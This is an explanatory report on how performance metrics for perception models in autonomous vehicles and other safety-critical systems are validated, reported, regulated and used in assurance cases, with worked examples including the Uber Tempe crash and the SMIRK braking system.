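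Aich and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.69 with a measure that gives more weight to errors in frames where the model is uncertain. They ran the model several times with random parts of the network switched off and used the spread of its answers as the weight. When they used the spread across several networks instead, the correlation rose to 0.80. The measure also contains weights that they tuned, so the correlation could be lower on models not used in the tuning.

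Many of the 82 models are variants of the same network, saved at different stages of training or weakened by switching off up to 30% of its units. A team choosing between finished candidates would compare models of more similar quality, and the correlation is probably lower among those.

The team then tested a small remote-controlled car on a real route with five turns and three crossing pedestrians. In this test, the unweighted average error in steering and throttle correlated better with the driving score than the uncertainty-weighted error did. No single offline measure was best in every setting.

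### The USC metric and collisions in simulation

These studies scored models that steer. For object detectors, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, proposed uncompromising spatial constraints (USC). The constraints require the predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the car, and to be no farther away than the object. The score for a box is

USC = IoGT × ADR.

IoGT is the share of the object's outline in the camera view that the predicted outline covers. ADR compares the distances to the closest, leftmost and rightmost points of the predicted box and the object's box. It is 1 if the prediction is at least as close as the object at all three points, and lower otherwise.

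Suppose a car 4.5 metres long is 10 metres directly ahead. If the detector places it a metre too far away or a metre too close, the intersection over union (IoU) is 0.64 in both cases. But USC is about 0.75 for the box placed too far away and 1 for the box placed too close. A box that is much too large and too close also scores 1, so USC needs to be paired with a metric that penalises imprecision.

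To check the metric, Liao and colleagues installed 12 camera-based detectors in a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. The car drove to a parking space while a pedestrian crossed its path. It braked fully if the detector reported an object within braking range. They ran 100 simulations per detector, varying the pedestrian, the timing and the light. The table gives the correlations with the collision rate, with ranges from the standard formula for 12 independent models. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines mean average precision (mAP) with errors in position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes.

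| Score | Correlation | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.70 | 0.21 to 0.91 |
| NDS | 0.81 | 0.43 to 0.94 |
| Mean USC | 0.81 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Average of NDS and mean USC | 0.93 | 0.75 to 0.98 |

The combined score did best, but USC alone was no better than NDS. Ten of the 12 detectors are fine-tuned versions of a single network, so the uncertainty is larger than the ranges suggest.

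The scenario also favours the metric. A box placed too close makes the simulated car brake early. This prevents a collision, and the test doesn't penalise early braking because it counts only collisions. On a motorway, braking early for a misplaced box could cause a rear-end crash.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) repeats these correlations without a new closed-loop test of the metric. The distance ratio, as printed, also gives the full value of 1 to a box that is too far away, which contradicts the paper's explanation.

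The same paper also estimates how many collisions a better detector would prevent. It assumes a correlation of −0.8 between detection score and collisions, and concludes that help from roadside sensors could reduce collisions at one junction from about 5.5 to 2.7 a year. The calculation converts scores into collisions using the chance variation in the yearly count. That variation would exist even if every car had an identical detector, so it cannot show how detector quality affects collisions. The paper acknowledges that the estimate relies on strong assumptions. A correlation can help to rank detectors, but converting a score into a collision rate requires measured collision rates.

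### Comparing plans instead of boxes

Another approach passes the detections to a planner and measures how much its plan changes. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on recorded trajectories to predict where a car will go over about four seconds. For each moment, it outputs a probability for every cell of a grid around the car. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's objects, then calculate

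PKL = Σₜ Σₓ Pₜ(x) ln(Pₜ(x) / Qₜ(x)),

where Pₜ(x) is the probability of being in cell x at time t according to the plan based on the truth, and Qₜ(x) is the same for the plan based on the detections. PKL, short for planning KL-divergence, is 0 for a perfect detector.

Suppose there are only two cells, "stopped" and "moving on", and a single moment. Given the true objects, the planner assigns stopping a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses a pedestrian ahead and that probability falls to 0.1, PKL is 1.76. If it misses a parked car behind and the probability falls to 0.89, PKL is 0.0005. PKL weights each error by its effect on the planner's output, whereas the danger-weighted metrics use formulas to set the weights.

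Philion and colleagues showed people pairs of faulty detections that PKL and NDS ranked in opposite order, and asked which was more dangerous. In 730 responses covering 75 scenes, people agreed with PKL's ranking 79% of the time. The participants were online workers without technical training, and some left comments suggesting they had misunderstood the task. Their answers are evidence of which errors look more dangerous, but the study did not measure crashes.

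PKL also depends on its planner. Even the best version of the planner put the car in the correct 30-centimetre cell only 19% of the time, and its most likely position was off by 1.27 metres on average. The method assumes that other road users do not react to the car within the four seconds.

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL ranked three detectors in the same order as mAP overall, but that the two metrics varied differently with speed, traffic density, rain and darkness. For one detector, PKL rose from 0.13 when the car was stationary to 1.35 in the slowest band of moving speeds, while mAP barely changed (0.49 and 0.51). Errors may well matter more when a car is moving off. But the planner has no route information, so at a junction it may be unable to predict whether the car will turn left or right, and some of the difference in PKL may come from that uncertainty.

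*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) instead measures how much an error changes the planner's cost, the quantity it minimises when choosing a path. The paper reports serious errors that PKL misses. In one example, faulty detections made the car brake about a hundred times more abruptly than the true objects would have. Two planner-based metrics can rate the same detections differently, and neither is necessarily better than an ordinary score. Liao and colleagues cite a validation study by Schreier and others in which NDS correlated better with collision rates than planner-based evaluation did.

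For a safety case, developers should at least calculate the score with the planner that will drive the car, and recalculate it whenever that planner changes. The score would still reflect the planner's weaknesses. If the planner ignores people who are away from pedestrian crossings, a detector that misses such a person loses no points because the plan does not change.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

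On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system detected.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
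|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
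| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions, and it treated objects in the class "other" as stationary. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and each change of class erased the evidence that she was moving across the road.

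The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. It needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, so it could still have stopped 2.5 seconds before impact, when about 48 metres remained.

When the system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. By the end of the delay a collision was unavoidable, and the design called only for a gradual slowdown and an alert. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Braking immediately, within the same limits, would still have left an impact speed of roughly 30 to 35 mph, so most of the chance to save her had gone before the delay began.

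A recall figure that counted any detected object would have been close to perfect, because the system tracked the pedestrian from 5.6 seconds before impact until the crash. A recall figure that counted only people classified as pedestrians would have recorded her as a miss, but one miss hardly affects an average over thousands of people. A breakdown by situation would have revealed the weakness only if someone had listed people pushing bicycles as a category and collected enough examples.

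Two less common scores would have been more informative. The number of classification changes per tracked object would have been unusually high, and the error in predicted position would have been large. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3.75 metres in 2.5 seconds, about the width of a lane, but the software predicted no movement.

Developers would have had to measure prediction error using the real detector's output. Human annotators' labels do not switch between "vehicle" and "other", so a prediction module tested on them would have kept its tracking history. The detector and the prediction module could each have passed a separate test even though the combination was dangerous.

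Better scores alone might not have prevented the crash. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the human operator was looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road. Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's emergency braking.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the revised system would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Recorded data can support such a claim because the recording stays valid until the new software first acts differently from the old.

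### Driving models without a separate detector

An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. It may not output pedestrian locations, in which case engineers can't set a required recall for pedestrian detection. On recorded data, developers usually measure how far the model's path is from the human driver's and how often that path would hit a recorded object.

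A model can score well on both measures without any information about its surroundings. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) describes a model that received only information about the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration, and scored about as well as leading methods on both. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so continuing the current motion is usually close to what the human driver did. *NeuroNCAP* notes that the nuScenes recordings contain no collisions, and instead tests end-to-end planners in simulated scenes where a crash is likely unless they react quickly.

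Some end-to-end models produce detections as an intermediate step. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* retrained one of them, SparseDrive, to put more weight on the side of each object nearest the car. The share of plans that would have hit something fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, or about two fewer in 6,000, even though the detection score (NDS) also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%. The test used recorded data, so it does not show how the car would have driven afterwards.

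Scores for such intermediate detections can help engineers diagnose a failure, but the model may detect a pedestrian and still plan a path through them. The performance requirement therefore has to describe the car's behaviour. For example, when a pedestrian steps into the road at least 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, the car must stay at least a metre away from them in all but one in 1,000 cases. Under the 3/n rule, showing this for just this scenario with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent closed-loop runs without a failure.

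Engineers can measure something like recall by running each scene twice, with and without the pedestrian, and calculating the share of scenes in which the pedestrian's presence makes the car brake in time. This shows whether the model responds to people, even if it never reports them. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) also argues from driving scenarios, for a model that follows spoken or written instructions, but its safety case applies only within the CARLA simulator.

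### Limits of simulation as evidence

Testing closed-loop requirements depends heavily on simulation, because it would be too dangerous to run 3,000 trials with real pedestrians. More runs do not correct a bias in the simulator, such as simulated pedestrians who always stop when a car approaches.

A simulator can bias results through its images, its physics or its other road users. A detector trained on photographs may perform differently on computer-generated images. Aich and colleagues note that the CARLA simulator does not yet include brick roads or potholes, which affected driving in their real-world tests. NAVSIM tests short plans in recorded scenes where other road users do not react. They found that its score correlated less well with driving in CARLA than their own measure did, probably because of its assumptions about other road users.

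Codevilla and colleagues expected the weak link between offline error and driving quality to hold in the real world, but were unsure whether the details of their correlations would. A simulator's bias is likely to distort comparisons between models less than absolute collision rates, as long as it affects all the models similarly. To use an absolute rate in a safety case, developers would have to repeat a sample of the simulated scenarios on a test track, with dummies instead of people, and compare when the car brakes and how close it comes.

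Simulation also covers only the scenarios that someone has programmed. If Uber's engineers had simulated only pedestrians at marked crossings with nothing in their hands, the software could have passed every run.

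## What a performance report must say, and who requires it

Regulators, accident investigators and carmakers that buy a detector from a supplier usually did not help develop it, so they depend on what its developers report. Even a correct figure can mislead them. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app whose makers claimed 99.8% accuracy for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If 2 in 1,000 moles are melanomas, an app that calls every mole harmless would also be 99.8% accurate.

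The cited news headline gives the figure for "ruling out cancer". That could instead be the share of all-clears that are correct, but the useless app would also score 99.8% on that measure. To interpret the claim, a doctor would need to know which measure the figure was, how common melanoma was among the test cases, and how many melanomas the app missed.

### Contents of a usable report

The table lists eight items that outsiders need, using the stop-sign detector as the example.

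| Item | Example for the stop-sign detector | Wrong conclusion if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function and context | Reports signs to a car that travels at up to 54 km/h | The detector also suits a faster car |
| Reason for each metric | Share of signs missed before the braking point, because later detections leave too little room to stop comfortably | A high mean average precision means few missed signs |
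| Threshold and its origin | One missed sign in 50,000, derived from one in 100,000 miles | The pass mark reflects the hazard, when developers actually set it just below their score |
| Data provenance | Who filmed and labelled the signs, where and when | The detector works on signs it has never seen |
| Results by situation | Signs tested and missed in each kind of weather and light | The average applies in fog |
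| Uncertainty | A confidence limit and the number of independent signs behind it | No misses among 100 signs means the detector never misses |
| Known failures | Signs half hidden by branches | The remaining errors are random |
| Limits of validity | Camera, software version, country and test dates | The result still holds after an update |

Data provenance includes how the developers separated test data from training data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a skin cancer data set may contain several pictures of the same patient. If developers divide it by picture, the same patient can appear in both the training and test data, which makes the score a less reliable measure of performance on new patients. Dividing it by patient avoids this. For road signs, developers would divide the data by sign, or preferably by street.

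Totals for each condition can also hide gaps. A test set might consist of 500 pictures of dry nights and 500 of rainy days. Half of it shows night and half shows rain, but it contains no rainy nights. Developers therefore need to report how many samples they have for each combination of conditions.

The right threshold depends on the system's role. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, a melanoma detector that replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients would have to outperform dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level of performance may be enough. They note that a comparison with human performance is incomplete until the developer specifies whether the benchmark is the average person or the best.

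### Model cards in theory and practice

The best-known reporting format is the model card, a short document that accompanies a model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and *EvalCards* (2025) describes it as one of the earliest formats for reporting on a model and its evaluation. Their proposal covers most of the items in the table. Developers are to report the intended uses, the reasons for choosing each measure, the evaluation data, results broken down by relevant factors, and caveats.

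For safety purposes, the proposal's main gap is that it has a field for the model's confidence threshold but none for the minimum performance that a particular use requires. A developer can therefore fill in every field and still leave a carmaker unable to tell whether a recall of 0.93 is enough.

In practice, many developers leave fields out or fill them in superficially. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

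| Category | Share of cards that include it |
|---|---|
| Evaluation metrics | over 90% |
| Safety evaluation | about 65% |
| Uses the model is not meant for | about 60% |
| Bias and fairness | about 60% |
| Interpretability | about 20% |

Developers often mentioned limitations and safety evaluation but rarely described them in depth. The sample covered many types of model, so the shares may differ for vehicle components, whose makers seldom publish such documents.

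*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) summarises earlier research with similar results. Developers mostly document model details, training data and intended use, and say less about limitations and evaluation procedures. One of the studies it cites also found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what independent users obtained, so even a complete card can contain unreliable performance figures.

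*Evaluation Cards* (2026) compiles published test results and rates how completely developers documented them. The paper warns that developers might present a high completeness rating as proof of a rigorous evaluation, which it calls "safetywashing". The project does not judge whether a test score is good enough for safety, because the criteria vary by jurisdiction and use.

### AMLAS records and error tables

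Developers who follow AMLAS keep similar information in several records. They note their design choices and the reasons for them in the model development log. The verification log covers the tests and how the team kept the verification data away from the developers. Another log lists the wrong outputs the system must be able to handle once it includes the model.

These records let an assessor trace a threshold back to a hazard, which the model card does not. But the developers write them for someone who will read the whole safety case. A carmaker comparing five detectors would need a summary, and the records are rarely public.

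An error table lists the conditions in which the component is known to fail, how often it fails in them, and how the rest of the system handles those failures. The example below uses the detector that missed 29 of 1,000 signs, 20 of them in fog. The breakdown of the other nine misses is invented.

| Condition | Signs tested | Missed | Miss rate | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 100 | 20 | 20% | The car does not drive in fog |
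| Clear, sign more than half hidden | 30 | 7 | 23% | The car has a map of known signs |
| Clear, sign fully visible | 870 | 2 | 0.2% | None |

Without the number of signs tested, fog would look almost three times as dangerous as branches, but the miss rate is slightly higher for signs half hidden by branches. The two misses in the last row may be the most worrying, because they happened in conditions where the car will certainly drive, nobody has explained them, and no other part of the system compensates for them.

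An error table can include only tested conditions. If the developers never tested signs with snow on them, the table has no row for snow, and a reader could conclude that snow causes no failures. The developers therefore also need to list the conditions they did not test.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law that requires developers to report performance. For systems it classes as high-risk, *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and providers must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. It does not name a metric or a minimum value. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that accuracy here means how well a system performs its intended task rather than the share of correct answers.

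The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what else the instructions must contain. Providers must also compile technical documentation to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission's *Annex IV* specifies its contents. The table compares the two lists.

| Item | Instructions for users | Technical documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Required | Required |
| Metrics and level of accuracy | Required | Required |
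| Why the metrics are appropriate | Not listed | Required |
| Origin of the pass mark | Not listed | Not listed |
| Information about the data | When appropriate | Where relevant, including provenance and labelling |
| Performance by condition | Known circumstances that may affect accuracy | Limitations, and accuracy for specific groups of people |
| Statistical uncertainty | Not listed | Not listed |
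| Known risks | Required | Required |
| Test reports | Not listed | All of them, dated and signed |

A hospital that buys a melanoma detector would therefore learn how accurate it is and which metrics were used to measure this, but the provider need not explain why it chose those metrics. A provider could also satisfy both lists without giving a confidence interval, and could state that fog reduces accuracy without saying by how much.

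European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18229-2, a standard on accuracy and robustness that will cover how to select, measure and validate metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to prescribe procedures but leave the difficult judgements, such as acceptable error rates, to providers and eventually to enforcement agencies.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026, partly because the standards were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A provider that sells the first unit of a product before the relevant date can generally keep selling that product without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

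Articles 13 and 15 largely do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, even after those dates. An annex to the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The laws on medical devices are in Section A, where the high-risk duties apply in full unless the Commission finds that the product's own law already gives equivalent protection. The laws on motor vehicles and civil aviation are in Section B, where only a few articles of the Act apply, not including Articles 13 and 15. When the Commission writes new technical rules under the Section B laws, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, but it can adapt them to the sector.

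The Omnibus also moved machinery, which includes many mobile robots, into Section B. The Commission has a firmer obligation for machinery, because it must add corresponding requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

### Driverless cars

The most important new requirements for automated driving come from the United Nations. Its forum on vehicle rules adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

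The forum adopted two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The second text, a global technical regulation, is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the global technical regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document a safety case, and monitor and report on the vehicles in use.

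According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that the texts rely more on these elements "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The manufacturer therefore has to use its safety case to justify the metrics and thresholds for a pedestrian detector. A draft guidance document, also on GlobalAutoRegs, explains how to show that a simulation is credible and which events to report after release, but it adds no obligations.

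This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, and a manufacturer can't pass just by training for a fixed test. But approval authorities have a harder job, because they have to judge each manufacturer's reasoning. Two manufacturers could gain approval with different measures, and buyers would have no common figure for comparing their detectors.

ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in December 2024, deals more directly with learned components in road vehicles. It covers how developers derive safety requirements for an AI component, check its data, test it and assemble evidence for an assurance argument. Because it applies to many kinds of component, it leaves the choice of metrics and pass marks to the developers.

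### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its AI rules. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares the industry for requirements on AI that assists people or works with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this generic framework to individual fields of aviation.

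*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency was still moving towards requirements for particular fields. The first proposal is meant to serve all these fields, so it is unlikely to set a required recall for a component such as a runway-sign detector. But aviation has fixed limits on the probability of system failures, and the developer has to derive the detector's required recall from them, as Pai did.

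In a 2026 paper for the UN's civil aviation organisation, EASA gives reasons why a test result may not carry over to new conditions. A learned system's performance depends heavily on its training and operational data, and the system may be sensitive to changes in its operating context or to model updates. EASA's approach therefore requires developers to define the conditions in which the component will work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) says that developers get no further guidance on how to do this, and proposes a method.

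### Guidance for defence and healthcare

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is advice for government test teams, so it does not impose a metric or threshold. It explains that test teams find it hard to generalise from particular tests of AI because outputs can be unpredictable, small changes in the input can alter them, and developers frequently change the system's configuration. A report on last month's version may therefore be weak evidence of how the current one performs.

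The guidebook recommends that testers join a project early, partly to check that each requirement is testable in practice as well as in principle. For example, an early check of the lane-keeping car's failure limit would have shown that direct testing is impractical and left time to plan other evidence.

The *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, adapts AMLAS to medicine. It tells manufacturers that high performance is not the same as safe performance, because a model can miss every rare variant of a disease and still score well overall.

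Under the guidance, manufacturers should therefore use several metrics and justify each one in terms of patient safety. The guidance says there is no single best balance between sensitivity and specificity, and sets no minimum for either. It also calls for a safety requirement on data drift, which occurs when the patients a model is used on come to differ from those in its training data. If a performance figure has no date, readers could miss such a change.

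### Standard metrics or metrics for each application

None of these documents sets a minimum recall for a pedestrian detector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues defend the AI Act's lack of such minimums, arguing that fixed metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work across the different uses the Act covers. Their argument is convincing for a law that covers both exam marking and medical devices, but less so for a narrow task such as detecting stop signs, because all cars in a country encounter the same signs.

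Standard metrics help buyers compare products, and a regulator can more easily notice when one manufacturer's detector is unusually poor. They also limit a developer's freedom to choose whichever measure looks best. But a standard score can combine errors that matter very differently. The F2 score, for example, is a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

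Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend reporting metrics separately, because combined scores make it harder to see which errors a developer has accepted. Suppose one melanoma detector has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.75, and another has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.92. Both have an F2 score of 0.79, although the first misses 25% of melanomas and the second only 8%.

Certification bodies can standardise the procedure and let the performance threshold vary. The audit catalogue for machine learning from TÜV AUSTRIA (2025), an inspection company, requires a statistical definition of the application domain, a performance threshold based on the risk, and tests on independently sampled data. The threshold can then differ between a warehouse robot and a car, but the developers of both must derive it and test against it in the same way.

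Developers could avoid much of the conflict by publishing the number of correct detections, misses and false alarms in each situation, at the threshold the car will use. Readers could then calculate precision, recall, F1 or an expected cost with their own weights, but not average precision. Developers would still have to add measures specific to the application, such as the share of signs missed before the braking point.

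### Selective reporting and commercial secrecy

A report can mislead even if every number in it is correct. A detector with a true recall of 0.90 has about a 6% chance of scoring 0.95 or better on a test set of 100 independent signs. If its developers run ten such tests and publish only the best result, their chance of reporting at least 0.95 rises to 45%. Choosing the most favorable of several metrics, thresholds or ways of excluding difficult images can also inflate the reported result.

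*Recital 74* of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, urges providers to give users clear information free of "misunderstandings or misleading statements". Recitals, the Act's introductory passages, help courts interpret the law but create no duties of their own. Annex IV's requirement to keep all test reports is more useful, because an authority that asks for the documentation should find the nine unpublished tests. Developers can guard against suspicion by recording the metrics, threshold and test set before testing, and by stating how many tests they ran.

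Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Results broken down by situation show competitors where a detector is weak, and could help someone deceive it. A detailed description of the data may reveal suppliers. But none of the eight items requires a company to publish the model, its training code or its images. A manufacturer could give the full report to an approval authority or an independent auditor and publish a shorter version. The public would then have to trust the auditor, so the published version should at least include the auditor's name, the software version and the conditions covered.

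A company can publish some of the most useful figures while revealing little about how its system works. Waymo, for example, would disclose nothing about its models by publishing the missing count of school bus encounters.

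## How an assurance case uses performance evidence

Developers have to connect the figures in a performance report to the safety claim through a series of smaller claims, because even a complete report does not establish that a system is safe. If one of these smaller claims is false or lacks evidence, the figures no longer support the safety claim.

### From the top claim to a test result

AMLAS provides argument patterns, which are templates with blanks that developers fill in for their own component. Paterson and colleagues draw them in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram notation with separate symbols for claims, context, assumptions and evidence.

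The top claim is that the stop-sign detector satisfies its safety requirements. Developers support it with one argument about the model's development and another about its deployment in the car.

For model development, an assurance case must show that the machine learning (ML) requirements, such as a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, are a valid translation of the safety requirements. It must also show that the model meets the ML requirements, with separate claims for performance and robustness.

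Test results come in at the bottom of the argument. A result shows only that the model met a requirement on one set of images. To conclude that it will do so on the road, developers need three more claims:

- Verification was independent of development, so nobody could tune the model to the verification data.
- The test data were sufficient to check the intent of the requirement in the operating context. If a requirement covers fog, pictures of thin mist may satisfy its wording but not its intent.
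- The test platform was representative of the computer and software in the car.

Suppose the only evidence is a statement that the detector is 95% accurate.

| Claim in the argument | What the bare score leaves unknown |
|---|---|
| The ML requirement is a valid translation | Whether accuracy limits the errors that lead to crashes |
| The model met the requirement on the test data | Whether 95% is above the pass mark |
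| Verification was independent | Whether developers had already tuned the model on the same pictures |
| The data were sufficient for the intent | Whether the pictures included fog, darkness and half-hidden signs |
| The platform was representative | Whether the car's computer gives the same outputs |

Developers can supply missing details about the data or the platform, or repeat the test. But if accuracy is the wrong measure, the claim of a valid translation fails, and more accuracy tests can't make it valid.

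*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues) described a forerunner of these patterns. Its argument for confidence in a model includes a claim that the performance metrics are appropriate for the ML requirement. Challenge ML01 arises in an assurance case when this claim has to be justified. The pattern has a place for the justification but gives no method for finding one.

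An assurance case can also use evidence about data. For example, if people pushing bicycles have caused failures before, developers should include enough examples of them in the training set and analyse the data to confirm this. That analysis supports a claim about the data set, but developers still need test results for this group to show that the trained model detects them.

The deployment part of the argument has its own tests. In the example from Paterson and colleagues, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights at lower precision. This makes the model in the car slightly different from the one the developers verified, so they rerun the verification on the car's hardware. They also need a process for detecting when assumptions about the system or its surroundings stop being true.

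### SMIRK, a complete published case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe what they believe is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors. SMIRK is an emergency braking system designed to protect pedestrians on country roads. It runs only in an industrial driving simulator, and its developers stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. They have published the software, 185 GB of labelled data and the safety case, which draws on 34 documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

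SMIRK's radar detects objects on a collision course. When impact is less than four seconds away, a learned component uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. A check called the safety cage rejects input that does not resemble the training data. If the system recognises a pedestrian, the car brakes with full force.

In a workshop, the team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake when it shouldn't, which the team calls ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. A driver cannot counteract ghost braking. The controllability rating for missed pedestrians seems generous, since automatic braking matters most when the driver has not noticed the pedestrian.

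The team set six performance requirements for objects less than four seconds from impact.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres |
| Misses | At most 7% within 50 metres |
| False positives | At most 0.1% per image within 80 metres |
| Repeated misses | In 99% of sequences of five images, no pedestrian within 80 metres missed in more than one image |
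| Position | Within 50 centimetres of the true position |
| Speed | At least ten images a second |

The strict limit on false positives fits the hazard ratings. An object that stays on a collision course for two seconds appears in 20 images. If errors were independent and a single false positive triggered braking, a system at the limit would still brake for about 2% of such objects.

If misses were independent between images, the detector would need a miss rate of about 3% per image to meet the limit on repeated misses. At a rate of 7%, two or more misses would occur in about 4% of five-image sequences, four times the permitted share.

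But real misses cluster, and the same limit then permits a serious failure. Suppose that, out of 100 pedestrians, a detector finds 99 in every image they appear in and never finds the other one. If every sequence shows one pedestrian and all pedestrians appear equally often, exactly 99% of sequences pass. The detector also meets the limits on accuracy and misses. Yet the team derived these numbers from the requirement that SMIRK identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios". The weak point is therefore the claim that the numbers correctly translate that requirement, which even perfect test results would not support.

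Borg and colleagues adapted the performance requirements from an earlier project on pedestrian detection at crossings and took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked that figure empirically and checked the four-second limit against braking distances at different speeds.

SMIRK operates only in a simulator, and it is tested in the same one, so the claim that the test platform is representative is easy to support. That claim would be the first to fail if SMIRK were moved to a real car. The tests vary the scenarios on a regular grid, which covers the chosen conditions evenly but does not reproduce how often they occur, and can miss a dangerous combination between two grid points. The team regards the grid as a necessary starting point and plans to add algorithms that search for failures.

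Borg and colleagues report three lessons that expose gaps in such a case. The simulator especially limited the validity of the negative examples (images without a pedestrian). Real roads have far more objects that might resemble a person than a simulator's library does, so the evidence against ghost braking is weaker than the strict limit suggests. They also found evaluating object detectors so unintuitive that a project team needs training in it. Finally, the formula a team uses to choose among candidate models sets the trade-off between missed pedestrians and false alarms. If only the machine learning engineers see it, they make a safety decision that the rest of the team may not know about.

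### Combining tests with evidence from operation

A test failure rate applies only while the component operates within its intended scope. It also says nothing about failures that the component detects in time. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, combine these factors in one calculation. With simplified symbols, their result is

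U ≤ T(1 − O − D) + O(1 − G).

U is the probability of an unsafe output without a warning. T is the upper confidence limit on the failure rate in tests, and O is the probability that someone uses the component outside its scope. D is the share of in-scope failures that the component flags, and G is the share of out-of-scope uses that it detects.

One example is a component that decides whether an image shows a stop sign. A failure is dangerous if the component misses the sign and gives no warning. The target for U is 0.2%, with a confidence level of 99.99%. To meet this target with test evidence alone, the component must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images. This limit is lower than 200, which is 0.2% of 100,000, because the required confidence level is so high.

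Suppose the scope is public streets in Germany. Cars sometimes cross the border, and the design of signs may change. Kläs and colleagues assume that this puts 0.05% of uses out of scope, and that every such use leads to a failure. The worst-case assumption is necessary because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope.

Detection during operation allows more failures in testing. If the component flags 85 of about 200 failures, D is about 0.30, again as a cautious limit. Satellite positioning can show that the car has left Germany. If trips abroad make up half of the out-of-scope uses and the car detects 99% of those trips, G is 0.495.

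| Evidence included | Highest permitted T | Highest permitted T with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| With out-of-scope use | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| With flagged failures as well | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| With detection of trips abroad as well | 0.25% | 0.15% |

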